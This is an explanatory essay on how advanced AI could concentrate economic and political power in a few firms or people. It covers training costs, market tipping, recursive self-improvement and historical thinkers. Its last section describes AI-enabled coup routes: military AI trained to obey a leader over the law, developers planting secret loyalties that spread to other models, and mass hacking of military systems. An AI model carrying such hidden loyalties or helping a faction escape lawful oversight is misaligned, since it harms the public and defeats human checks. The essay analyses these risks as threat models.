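# Advanced AI in Few Hands: Concentration of Capability and the Risk That People Are Outclassed

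## What the worry is and where it comes from

A handful of companies train the world's most capable artificial intelligence systems, and those systems already do some kinds of work better than most people can. Writers on AI governance worry that if this continues, a few owners will hold the strongest AI while everyone else's labour and judgement lose much of their value. The worry is partly economic, about wages and profits, and partly political, about who can still refuse the owners and enforce that refusal. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener had written down most of this idea by November 1947, before the AI industry existed.

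### Frontier models and the firms that train them

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a program that uses them to turn an input (a question, a page of code, an image) into an output. To set the parameters, a developer trains the model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through it, adjusting the parameters slightly each time to reduce errors, and later rewarding it for good answers and completed tasks. Training the largest models occupies many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and the developer pays for it before there is anything to sell. When the trained model is run, its parameters stay fixed, each answer uses a modest amount of computing, and the total cost rises with use. Whoever holds the parameters can run as many copies as the available chips allow.

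A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability reached so far, and a frontier developer is a firm that trains such models. In late 2026, the main American frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Chinese firms such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Xiaomi compete with them and publish the parameters of many of their models, so outsiders can run and alter them. Models released this way are called open-weight.

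*Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, raises the possibility that AI progress will come to depend less on expensive training and more on the computing a model uses while it answers. Many more firms could then develop frontier models.

### A chain of four claims

The worry is easier to judge as a chain, since each link could fail without the others.

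1. The cost of building the strongest AI, and the demand for it, leave it to a few firms.
2. Within those firms, a few people make the decisions.
3. The firms' systems come to outperform most people at most valuable work.
4. The rest of society then loses the means to bargain with those people or to correct them.

Concentration starts mainly with economies of scale, because a firm pays for training once and spreads the cost over all its customers. But which few firms dominate depends on whether one counts hardware or models. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Of these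 five companies, only Google is also a main frontier developer, so the firms that dominate hardware are largely different from those with the best models.

The claim about decisions inside the firms has a present and a future version. The future version is a forecast based on the fact that large undertakings have so far needed large workforces, whose members can object or leave. 80,000 Hours points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. With enough capable AI, a small group could do comparable things without persuading all those people that the work is acceptable. Stead and Hobbs apply the same reasoning to chief executives, who depend on a board and on senior managers who could challenge them. Loyal AI systems might make their support unnecessary. The present version concerns who makes the decisions at frontier developers today,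 which is a question of fact that does not depend on how good their systems are.

Most people have bargaining power because others need something from them. Stead and Hobbs list their labour, their custom as buyers, their role in armed forces and their cooperation in governing, and argue that automation could undermine all of these. But the loss of bargaining power, the last step in the argument, does not follow from the three before it. Pensioners have no labour to withhold, yet politicians still court them because they vote. 80,000 Hours answers this kind of objection by arguing that elections might continue but lose much of their force. A government that drew nearly all its revenue from AI companies would no longer have a financial reason to keep its workers healthy and content, and events might move faster than the election cycle. The disagreement is about how much of ordinary people's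 political weight depends on their usefulness and how much depends on laws that would survive its loss, which is probably the hardest part of the argument to settle in advance.

80,000 Hours ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world but gives several reasons it might not arise. Important capabilities might stop improving at a fairly low level. Automating AI research might bring only small gains, allowing rivals to catch up. Existing regulation might redistribute the proceeds, and people who do not trust AI systems to follow instructions may hesitate to use them to seize power. Concentration could also reduce some dangers, since a sole developer would feel no competitive pressure to skimp on safety and fewer people would have access to models that could help them make biological weapons.

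### Concentration, and four ways to be outclassed

AI can outclass people without being concentrated in a few firms, and it can be concentrated without outclassing anyone. Suppose forty firms in a dozen countries each sell a system that drafts contracts better than nearly any lawyer. No firm can dictate terms, because customers can switch, but lawyers still lose income. Now suppose one firm owns the only translation program on the market, and it makes so many mistakes that every serious publisher still hires a translator. That firm has a complete monopoly, but its program outclasses nobody. Competition law could break up the monopoly but would do nothing for the lawyers. The two problems also need separate evidence, because market share doesn't show whether a system outperforms people, and a test score doesn't show how many firms could match it.

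"Outclassed", like "few", needs a careful definition. The meaning is clear for a single task. A system outclasses a named group of people when it does the task better than they do. Chess is an old example. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) thought that a machine looking two moves ahead could play a passable game, and he accepted Claude Shannon's conjecture that an improved design might reach a high amateur or even master level. Machines have since overtaken every human player, but people still play chess professionally.

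An occupation is harder for AI to take over than a single task, because it combines many tasks with responsibility for the result and other people's trust. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could automate all human tasks by 2047, but put the same chance for all human occupations at 2116. These forecasts are now old, but the 69-year gap is still odd, because an occupation consists largely of tasks. Either the respondents thought that jobs involve much more than tasks, or the wording of the question changed their answers. Both explanations are reasons to be cautious about inferring from test results that AI can take over jobs.

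In the economy as a whole, a person who is worse than a machine at everything can still find work, so long as machines are scarce enough that their owners keep them for the most profitable uses. The danger is that the going wage falls below what someone can live on. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener gave the example of a labourer with pick and shovel, who could not compete with a steam shovel at any rate of pay that would keep him alive. Economists track the broader effect by how income is divided between labour and capital. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the economist Anton Korinek put labour's present share at two-thirds and thought that AI able to replace workers might shrink it considerably.

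In politics, the contest is instead between people who control powerful AI and people who do not. Stead and Hobbs, borrowing from the sociologist Max Weber, define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. People are outclassed politically when they can no longer secure those outcomes against a better-equipped opponent, whether or not machines have taken their jobs.

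Stead and Hobbs reserve the term "extreme AI-driven power concentration" for cases that meet three conditions. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, they must use that power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result must become so entrenched that it "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed". A firm that had an enormous lead but never used it against anyone would not qualify, nor would a dictatorship that collapsed after ten years. 80,000 Hours sets the threshold at a small number of people making all the important decisions about the future. The present world is far from meeting either definition. According to 80,000 Hours, no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns as much as 1%. Nearly all the concentration that researchers can measure today is far milder, and only an argument about mechanisms connects it to the extreme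 kind.

### From Wiener to Bostrom

Wiener, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had worked on anti-aircraft prediction during the Second World War. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, the atomic bombings led him to refuse further dealings with government or industry, because he feared what secretive military and industrial organisations might do with computers. In the introduction to *Cybernetics*, he discussed both the outclassing of people and the concentration of power within two pages. He wrote that once machines had devalued routine mental work as they had devalued muscle, a person of average ability or less "has nothing to sell that it is worth anyone's money to buy". He took the warning to American trade union leaders, who were sympathetic but, in his judgement, wholly unprepared for questions of that size. He saw only a very slight hope that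 a better understanding of society would outweigh his field's contribution to the concentration of power.

In *Le Monde*, the Dominican friar Dominique Dubarle reviewed *Cybernetics* and imagined a machine that would govern by predicting how whole populations behave. Wiener replied in the 1954 revised edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings* that such a machine was far too crude to take control of anyone. He thought the danger was its use "by a human being or a block of human beings" to control the rest. He also expected resistance to public control, observing that industrialists habitually maintain that a new technology is no business of the government and belongs to whichever entrepreneurs care to invest. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, he later added that people may come to understand how a machine performs a task only long after it has finished, when their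 criticism is of little use.

The British statistician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Alan Turing, was more hopeful. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defined this as a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and Good foresaw an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. His definition compares the machine with people in general and does not address who would own it.

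Ownership became a prominent issue in 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether a leap in AI would put one project ahead or advance the whole economy. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which develops tools that help to improve one another and keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team gave the first public demonstration of the computer mouse in 1968, along with hypertext and video conferencing, and used its own tools to build better ones. The team did not take over any industry, and it dispersed after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights,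 which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought the comparison missed what would be new. Human inventors improve their tools but not their own brains. An AI that could redesign itself would improve the inventor too, and above some threshold its progress would run away. Hanson listed factors that decide how far the best competitor pulls ahead. The gap widens when a design depends on a few crucial choices or when early wins make later ones easier, and it narrows when information leaks or competitors share standards. Yudkowsky agreed with these factors and added the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work, but the two disagreed about which factors would matter most. Yudkowsky also objected to treating dominance as harmful in itself, since a mind more powerful than all its rivals might leave people alone.

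In a 2014 book on superintelligence, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed how large the project to build it might be, and argued that much depended on speed. If AI took decades to go from human-level to vastly more capable, the news would get out and governments could respond. If it took months or years, a small group in a state, company or university might keep it secret. Bostrom added that a government that saw this as a security matter would probably be watching the most promising private projects, and could nationalise them or shut them down. If the transition took hours or days, outsiders would have almost no time to react. He considered a slow transition improbable. Today's frontier developers sell access to much of what they build, so they don't closely match the picture of a secret project. They are closer to Wiener's picture, in which firms and governments hold the machines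 and the public has less and less to offer in exchange.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Economic theory can explain why costs would leave the frontier to a few firms, and under what conditions a lead would last. Counting those firms requires records of staff, chips, revenue and model performance, which are reliable for their date but soon become outdated. Controlled tests can show that a system outperforms particular people at a particular task. Records of use and employment provide better evidence about whole jobs, although a fall in hiring can have several causes. A case report proves that something can happen, but not how often. Surveys show what experts and the public expect, which is weak evidence about the future but somewhat better evidence about what voters might support. The most direct evidence on lost bargaining power is the record of laws and oversight. Legal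 texts set out which means of correction people have on paper, but only the use of those means in practice can show whether they work.

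## Economic theory: why a few firms build the strongest systems

In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other language model. That month, in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued that the costs of the business would push it towards one or a few suppliers. When they revised the paper fourteen months later, sixteen laboratories had models that outscored the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where users vote between two models' answers. In the revision, *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024; journal version 2025) kept the argument about costs but had to reconcile it with a market in which firms overtook one another every few months.

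### Fixed costs and natural monopoly

Training a model is the largest fixed cost (a cost that does not rise with use). Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the computing alone for training Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023. Adapting the model to a particular use, such as a hospital's treatment records, adds another, much smaller fixed cost. After that, the developer pays only to run it. In late 2024, OpenAI charged $1 for 100,000 tokens (pieces of text about the length of a syllable) from GPT-4o, a price that Korinek and Vipra took to be close to OpenAI's own cost.

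Costs of this kind produce economies of scope as well as economies of scale. One model can copyedit, plan a holiday and look for errors in computer code, so a single company can serve all these uses more cheaply than separate companies that each train a model from scratch.

Economists call a market a natural monopoly if one firm can supply everything customers want at a lower total cost than several firms could. Suppose training a model costs $10 billion, running it costs $2 per unit of output, and customers want 10 billion units. One firm spends $10 billion on training and $20 billion on running, for a total of $30 billion, or $3 a unit. If three firms split the market equally, they still spend $20 billion on running, but each trains its own model. Together they spend $50 billion, or $5 a unit, and the extra $20 billion pays for two more models that do the same job. In general, with a training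 cost F, a running cost c per unit and total demand Q, n firms spend nF + cQ, so every firm after the first adds F to the total cost.

The definition covers only costs, so a lone supplier in this example could charge $6 a unit, leaving customers worse off than if three wasteful firms charged $5. But the three firms would struggle to hold their price at $5. Once the models exist, any price above $2 more than covers the cost of running them, so firms with identical products keep undercutting one another until the price is about $2. Economists call this Bertrand competition. At $2, the firms recover their running costs, but each loses the $10 billion it spent on training. Some must then merge, leave the market, or make a product different enough to charge more for.

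The number of firms that survive depends on whether training costs or the market grows faster. If customers pay $5 a unit, the industry earns $30 billion above its running costs, enough to train three models at $10 billion each. If the next generation costs $30 billion to train, the same market supports only one. But if the better models also triple sales, there is room for three again. Korinek and Vipra think rising investment increasingly pushes the industry towards natural monopoly while the growing market offsets this, and they say it is unclear which effect will be stronger. The theory therefore gives good reason to expect few firms at the frontier, but a much weaker basis for predicting whether there will be one or six.

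### Scarce inputs and first movers

Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute (the computing capacity used to train and run AI models) for frontier systems grew by a factor of 3.09 a year over fifteen years. Laboratories kept spending partly because scaling laws, statistical regularities that predict how much a model will improve with more compute, make very large investments less risky. Korinek and Vipra say simple extrapolation could lead to trillion-dollar models by the end of the decade, though they add that no sector can outgrow the whole economy forever. Starting from Gemini Ultra's $130 million, the growth rate they cite gives a figure closer to $350 billion in 2030, but almost no company could afford either amount.

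An entrant with enough money still has to obtain chips and training data. The chips come from a highly concentrated industry. Good public text is running short, and Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79% of American news sites were blocking the programs OpenAI uses to collect it. The shortage favours companies with private data from search engines, email or video sites. Developers can generate artificial training data instead, but this takes compute.

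The shortage of skilled researchers reinforces itself. Researchers take years to train, and they prefer to work where there is a lot of compute and where other strong researchers already are. A new firm therefore has to hire them away from the leaders at a premium. Universities lose them too. According to figures cited by Korinek and Vipra, the share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 73% in 2022, which leaves fewer people to teach the next group.

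Firms that started early have already secured large amounts of all three inputs, which is most of what Korinek and Vipra mean by a first-mover advantage. Korinek and Vipra leave open whether this advantage will last.

### How the market could tip

Korinek and Vipra write that many digital platform markets went through years of rapid entry and heavy losses before one or a few surviving firms began to earn monopoly profits. Investors tolerated the losses because each hoped to own a survivor. A market "tips" when one firm's advantage becomes self-reinforcing and customers move to that firm.

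Frontier AI has economies of scale and scope similar to those that helped tip those markets, but its network effects are much weaker. People join a social network because their friends are on it, whereas a ChatGPT user gains almost nothing when a stranger signs up. User data improves both kinds of product, but it is not the main source of a model's quality. Korinek and Vipra also cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that extra data can favour the lagging firm if the value of additional data falls quickly enough as a firm gathers more.

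Habit may matter more, because people stay with the product they know even when a rival's is nearly as good. In November 2024, the gap in leaderboard scores implied that voters would prefer OpenAI's top model to Google's second-ranked one only about 55% of the time, yet OpenAI had a large lead in users and revenue.

Korinek and Vipra add one force that platforms never had, a feedback loop in which tools help build better tools, as Hanson imagined at UberTool. This could keep widening a lead in coding models as long as further progress does not become harder too quickly.

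### Suppliers that are also rivals

A firm can also gain power over a market by joining with its suppliers or distributors, which economists call vertical integration. Google designs its own chips and trains its models on them, and both Google and Microsoft build models into their office software. Korinek and Vipra worry that a vertically integrated firm could deny a rival an essential input or a route to customers. When they wrote, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier and was also developing competing models, a position they thought it could use to "strangle OpenAI".

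Integration has benefits too. If a chip designer and a model developer are separate companies, each adds its own markup. A merged company can increase the combined profit by charging customers a lower price. Merging also removes the risk that one company invests in specialised equipment and the other then demands better terms.

Financial disclosures from 2026 show how close these ties have become. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, in the newsletter capefearadvisors, which drew on reporting about OpenAI's accounts. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Anthropic computing power, resell its Claude models and compete with it, and Amazon and Google also invest in it, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, a Hindustan Times article on Anthropic's prospectus for its planned share sale.

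Sharma (2026) argues in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* that such deals make the industry look competitive while it consolidates, because they bind the most promising developers to the companies they might otherwise displace. If so, counting developers overstates the number of independent competitors. The accounts show that developers depend on their suppliers, but they can't show whether a supplier has used that dependence to hold a developer back.

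### Why customers pay for systems that beat people

Low cost per use would favour a few large sellers even if their AI were mediocre, but customers also reward developers for ever stronger systems, because these save more human work. Suppose a publisher can pay a translator $50 to translate a document. If a model's draft takes $40 worth of a translator's time to check and repair, the publisher will pay at most $10 for the draft. If the next version's draft needs only $5 of repair, the publisher will pay up to $45. If each draft costs the developer $2 to run, the most it can earn per document rises from $8 to $43. The new model can bring in this much more without being five times as accurate, as long as translators no longer have to redo most of the work.

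Profit can therefore rise steeply at about the point where a system outperforms the person who would otherwise do the job. A stronger system outperforms more people, including better-paid ones, so its developer can compete for a larger sum of wages. Korinek and Vipra reason that if a model could do any cognitive task a person can, and machines did the physical work, its market would be the entire world economy, about $100 trillion. They cite an estimate that the whole generative AI market was worth $3 billion in 2023. Their reasoning assumes that wages stay the same, though. If translators accept $30 to keep their work, the model's value falls from $45 to $25.

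The wage limits the price a developer can charge, but competition from a rival usually sets a lower limit. Suppose a second developer sells translations at its running cost of $2, and each needs $10 of repair, so the publisher pays $12 in total. The leader's translations need only $5 of repair, so it can charge up to $7 before the publisher prefers the rival. Its better quality is worth $5 a document, far less than $43. But at $6.99 the leader could in principle win every customer who wants a translation, and $5 on each of a billion documents is $5 billion.

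A developer can serve more customers by running more copies of its model, so a small edge in quality can bring a very large reward. A slightly better human translator gains less from her edge because she can only translate so many pages a day. The effect is strongest when every customer wants the same thing. If some care most about speed and others about privacy or a particular language, several models can survive, each the best choice for some customers. The narrow margins on the leaderboard suggest that this was partly true in 2024, since users still preferred a lower-ranked model's answer to many requests.

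### Why each firm races

Suppose two developers together earn $20 billion from customers after running costs. Careful development costs each firm $2 billion, and racing costs $6 billion. If both move at the same speed, they split the $20 billion equally. If only one races, its better model earns $18 billion of the total. The table shows the first firm's profit in each case.

| | Rival goes slowly | Rival races |
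|---|---|---|
| **Firm goes slowly** | $8 billion | nothing |
| **Firm races** | $12 billion | $4 billion |

Each firm earns more by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and each earns $4 billion when it could have earned $8 billion. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Even a firm whose managers want a slower pace loses money by slowing down alone. It gains only if the rival slows too, which takes an agreement that each side can check or that somebody enforces. The table leaves out harm to everyone else, such as harm from the skimping on safety that Korinek and Vipra, like 80,000 Hours, think competition may encourage.

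The dilemma depends on how much of the market a firm gains by taking the lead. If a firm that raced alone brought in $13 billion, it would make $7 billion after costs, less than the $8 billion it could make if both firms went slowly. Its slow rival would still make $5 billion, more than it would by racing too, so neither firm would race. Anything that makes customers less likely to switch for a small improvement weakens the incentive to race.

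At least one frontier developer describes its position much as the table does. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company makes clear in its prospectus that it will not slow the frontier by itself, and claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to "close the loop", meaning to have AI systems improve AI systems. This is evidence of what the company tells investors. Companies use prospectuses to list the ways their business might fail, and a firm that wants to go fast has reason to say that its competitors leave it no choice. Mowshowitz thinks the company downplays in the document both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

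### Price wars, entry and imitation

Korinek and Vipra supply much of the evidence against a simple monopoly forecast. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months it had one of the three top-ranked models. Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign of how open the market is to anyone willing to spend enough. OpenAI released seven updates to GPT-4 in under 20 months, while the cost of a given amount of output fell by 92%. Meta, which entered the market late and earns its money from advertising, gave its models away. Many observers thought that the leading laboratories' prices barely covered their running costs, which is close to what Bertrand's model of price competition predicts.

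A price war isn't evidence for or against tipping, because platform markets also had price wars before their shake-outs. Departures and widening profit margins would be stronger evidence of tipping. Some departures came in 2024, when Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal, and Amazon and Google made similar arrangements with Adept and Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of competing at the frontier played an important part in all three.

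The evidence on margins is mixed. Persuasion's *An AI Crash Is a Real Possibility* reports that the leading developers began offering discounts of up to 75% in mid-2026, and interprets the cuts as a bet that the survivors will later collect monopoly profits. It also claims that AI companies lose money on virtually all their users. Anthropic's accounts contradict this, at least on the cost of serving paying customers. In the first half of 2026, the company took in $16.29 billion and spent $2.38 billion on serving them, according to a calculation in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. That left 85 cents of each dollar, up from 12 cents a year earlier. Partner fees and marketing costs reduced the 85 cents to 66.

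Margins like these are far above what Bertrand competition predicts, but they need not mean monopoly. Anthropic says its customers want more than its chips can supply, and a firm that can't serve extra customers gains nothing by cutting its price. A chip shortage alone could therefore keep prices high even among several competing firms. Anthropic also warns that its margins may shrink when new hardware arrives before the revenue to pay for it.

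High running costs also weaken the case for natural monopoly. In the earlier example, where each unit costs $2 to run, three firms together spend 67% more than one firm would. If each unit costs $20 to run, a single firm spends $210 billion and three firms spend $230 billion, only about 10% more. Customers might willingly pay that for a choice of supplier. A very large supplier may also bid up the price of chips and electricity, so that its cost per unit rises as it grows.

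The accounts available so far show more spending on training than on running models. Tom's Hardware puts serving customers at no more than 27% of Anthropic's spending on compute, with at least two-thirds going to training, research and internal use. A firm short of chips chooses this split to some extent. The split would also change if models did more of their computing while answering, which 80,000 Hours thought might let more firms reach the frontier.

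Followers also benefit from falling compute prices. According to figures Korinek and Vipra cite, the compute in frontier models grew 4.1-fold a year while spending on it grew 3.09-fold, which implies that a given amount of compute became about a quarter cheaper every year. At that rate, a training run that cost $130 million would cost about $42 million four years later, before any improvement in methods. Followers know which approaches worked, can study open-weight models, and can train their own systems partly on the answers of a stronger one. Laboratories became more secretive after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, which slows imitation, but patents don't protect these products in the way they protect many others.

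All this helps a firm match last year's best models, but building this year's costs more than ever. The likely result is many capable models slightly behind a few expensive ones. How much the leading firms can charge depends on the task. If correcting a cheap model's translation costs only $1, a firm with a perfect model can charge at most $1 more. On tasks where the cheap model still fails, such as long engineering projects, the leading firms may keep a large premium.

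### What a crash would do

AI could also be enormously useful without making anyone much money. *The AI Bust Scenario That No One Is Talking About* (Smith, 2025) compares it with air travel, a high-tech service of great value to passengers that earns the airlines next to nothing. The economist Brad DeLong, who reposted the piece, thought it highly likely to be correct. If so, developers might compete for decades without anyone becoming rich enough to dominate. But an industry with thin profits can still consolidate, as US airlines did when they merged into four large carriers after a run of bankruptcies.

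Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, expects something similar in AI. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) warned in November that a bust like those of the railways could let the dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) also uses the term "Big AI" for what the largest technology companies are trying to become by using their existing market power. Wheeler's argument is a serious reply to anyone reassured by price wars, because it implies that the resulting losses can lead to concentration.

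In the cost theory's example with three firms and a price of $2, each firm loses $10 billion on every generation of models. A firm that also earns $50 billion a year from advertising can absorb these losses for a long time, but a firm that sells only AI depends on investors to keep funding it. Once they stop, a competitor can buy its chips, models and contracts for much less than they cost.

The sums are large enough to make a crash plausible. Prospect's *AI's railroad to corruption* reports an estimate by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that American spending on data centres will reach $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or 3.63% of GDP a year. Railway building took 2.24% of GDP a year between 1870 and 1890, a period that included the panic of 1873. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest stated contracts for compute would cost it about $103 billion a year once the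 suppliers deliver, more than twice its annualised revenue in mid-2026. Contracts like these turn a running cost into a fixed one, because the company owes the money whether or not customers come. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion in cash to set against these commitments.

Wheeler's forecast depends on buyers still being strong after the crash, but the most likely buyers have invested heavily in the firms they would absorb. According to Sharma, Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026. Sharma fears that such stakes would spread one firm's failure to the others. The large technology companies have other businesses, so they would probably outlast firms that specialize in AI, but they might have less to spend on acquisitions than the railway comparison suggests.

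Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* predicts that infrastructure owners will capture most of the gains whether the boom lasts or ends in consolidation, but it says open-weight models could survive a bust and support later innovation. Anyone who had downloaded such a model could keep using it after its developer failed, but would still need to buy or rent the chips to run it.

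## Theory: how a lead in AI could become lasting power

A firm that dominates an ordinary market can raise its prices and choose its customers, but it still pays tax, answers to courts and can lose its place to a rival. Anyone who expects AI to give a few people more lasting power than that has to explain why those limits would fail. Four arguments for this view concern the speed of automated research, the number of people a large undertaking needs, the reasons governments have to look after their citizens, and the quality of the advice the public receives.

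### Automated research and the length of a lead

The argument from automated research runs as follows.

1. AI systems will come to do most of the work of improving AI.
2. Better systems will make further improvements faster, so progress will accelerate.
3. The developer that gets there first will accelerate first.
4. Its lead will therefore grow until nobody can challenge it.

The same lead in time produces a larger lead in capability when progress is faster. If capability doubles every *d* months and a rival follows the same path *m* months behind, the leader is 2^(*m*/*d*) times as capable. A six-month lead makes the leader 1.4 times as capable as the rival if capability doubles yearly, and 64 times as capable if it doubles monthly.

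| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage, rival six months behind | Leader's advantage, rival one month behind |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 1.06 times |
| 6 months | 2 times | 1.1 times |
| 3 months | 4 times | 1.3 times |
| 1 month | 64 times | 2 times |

The last column shows how much the leader's advantage depends on secrecy. If its methods leak within a month, even doubling its capability every month leaves the leader only twice as capable as its rival.

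*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. It estimates that a model gains about 4.5 points each time its effective training compute doubles. Effective compute is the computing used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If "64 times as capable" means 64 times the effective compute, the lead is about 27 points, and a 1.4-fold lead is about two points. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025.

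A constant six-month lead becomes a larger lead in capability only while progress is speeding up. If progress slows, the same six months again amount to a small difference. The argument that the lead would grow therefore depends on whether AI research done by AI would keep accelerating.

### Does the feedback sustain itself?

I. J. Good thought that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues explain that it might not, because each improvement may make the next one harder to find. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has needed more and more researchers. They ask whether AI progress would show self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that it would speed up even if a developer added no more people or chips.

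In their model, better algorithms make systems more capable, more capable systems add to the research effort, and more research produces better algorithms. The loop sustains itself if the product of three quantities exceeds one:

(return to research) × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from better algorithms) > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of the effort behind it. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both have roughly tripled every year, so they set this term at 1. They put the last term at 6.5, using the same relation between computing and index scores as above. The middle term must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index must raise the productivity of AI research by more than about 15%.

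There is almost no direct evidence on that middle term. As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic staff reported that Claude had made them four times as productive, and assume the gain was about zero when Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared. A fourfold gain over the 16 points since then is about 9% a point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have taken a more than ninefold gain over the same 16 points. They think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and conclude that the loops are not yet strong enough but seem to be getting stronger.

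That conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and the most recent points may have been worth more than the early ones. The 15% depends on algorithmic efficiency tripling each year, but Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate of tenfold growth. With that figure and the other inputs unchanged, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9%. But OpenAI says its internal use of AI for coding has grown very quickly, so research effort may be more than tripling each year, which would raise the threshold. "Not yet" is the best available estimate, but nobody outside the laboratories has the data to measure this properly.

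Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one. Even if that process became free, the total cost would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary episode a growth spurt. Shortages could also end a growth spurt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 was used for experiments, so a laboratory with many new ideas might have to wait for chips to test them. Some better algorithms also help only in larger training runs.

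An acceleration might also stay narrow. Computers can easily check a proof or test whether code runs faster, so AI may improve quickly at mathematics and software but slowly at messier work. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term. A developer 64 times ahead at making software efficient would not necessarily be 64 times better at running a ministry or winning over voters. Cunningham and colleagues warn, however, that a small gap in technical skill could become a large gap in power.

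MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect very fast progress for a different reason. The world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, but they estimate that the total cognitive work AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times faster than the total humans can do. Once the two totals are similar in size, the combined effort will grow at close to the AI rate. They think this would bring a century of technological progress in under a decade.

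Their argument doesn't depend on a self-sustaining loop, because much of the growth comes from buying more chips. For the same reason, it gives little support to the idea of a single winner. Any developer that can afford the chips can take part, so the world might change extremely fast while four or five firms stay roughly level.

So far, rivals such as xAI have caught up with the leaders quickly. But people still did most of the research during that time, so this is weak evidence about what would happen once AI does most of it. 80,000 Hours also says that competitors might follow with intelligence explosions of their own, and that a leader's monopoly may be temporary. A temporary lead matters most if the leader can use it to gain something that lasts longer, such as control of a government.

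### Acting without other people's cooperation

If obedient AI systems can replace the workers that large projects have needed, whoever controls the best systems can carry out plans that most people would refuse to join. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply this reasoning to seizing governments in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). The 80,000 Hours profile agrees with them, but Hadshar also wrote that profile, so it is not independent support.

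If each person in a plot has a 2% chance of exposing it, a plot that needs 100 people has a 13% chance of staying secret, while one that needs five people has a 90% chance.

80,000 Hours describes three ways a few people could gain control of a military that relied on AI. Officials might have the military's AI systems trained to obey a particular leader instead of the law. A developer might give its models a secret loyalty, which those models could pass on to the systems they help build. Or a group with much better hacking tools could take over many military systems at once.

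Very small forces have overthrown governments without advanced AI. According to 80,000 Hours, 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Such coups succeed when everyone else holds back out of fear, confusion or a belief that the plotters have already won. AI might help plotters spread that belief.

The same cases suggest a problem with the argument. If ten soldiers can be enough for a coup, a shortage of plotters can't be the main protection against one. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, probably in large part because officials, judges and other soldiers would not obey the new rulers afterwards. To overcome this, plotters would need AI that could replace much of the state as well as the soldiers who carry out the coup. They would also need machines that could do physical jobs, such as repairing power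 lines and guarding prisons.

For such a plot to succeed, armed forces would also have to give lethal weapons to autonomous systems on a large scale, and their checks on those systems would have to fail. Researchers have trained models with hidden objectives, but 80,000 Hours calls the examples so far very basic and easy to detect. The plotters would have to trust their own AI, since a system that disobeys its lawful owners may disobey them too. None of these obstacles is permanent, and competition between states could push armies to automate before they can test the systems well.

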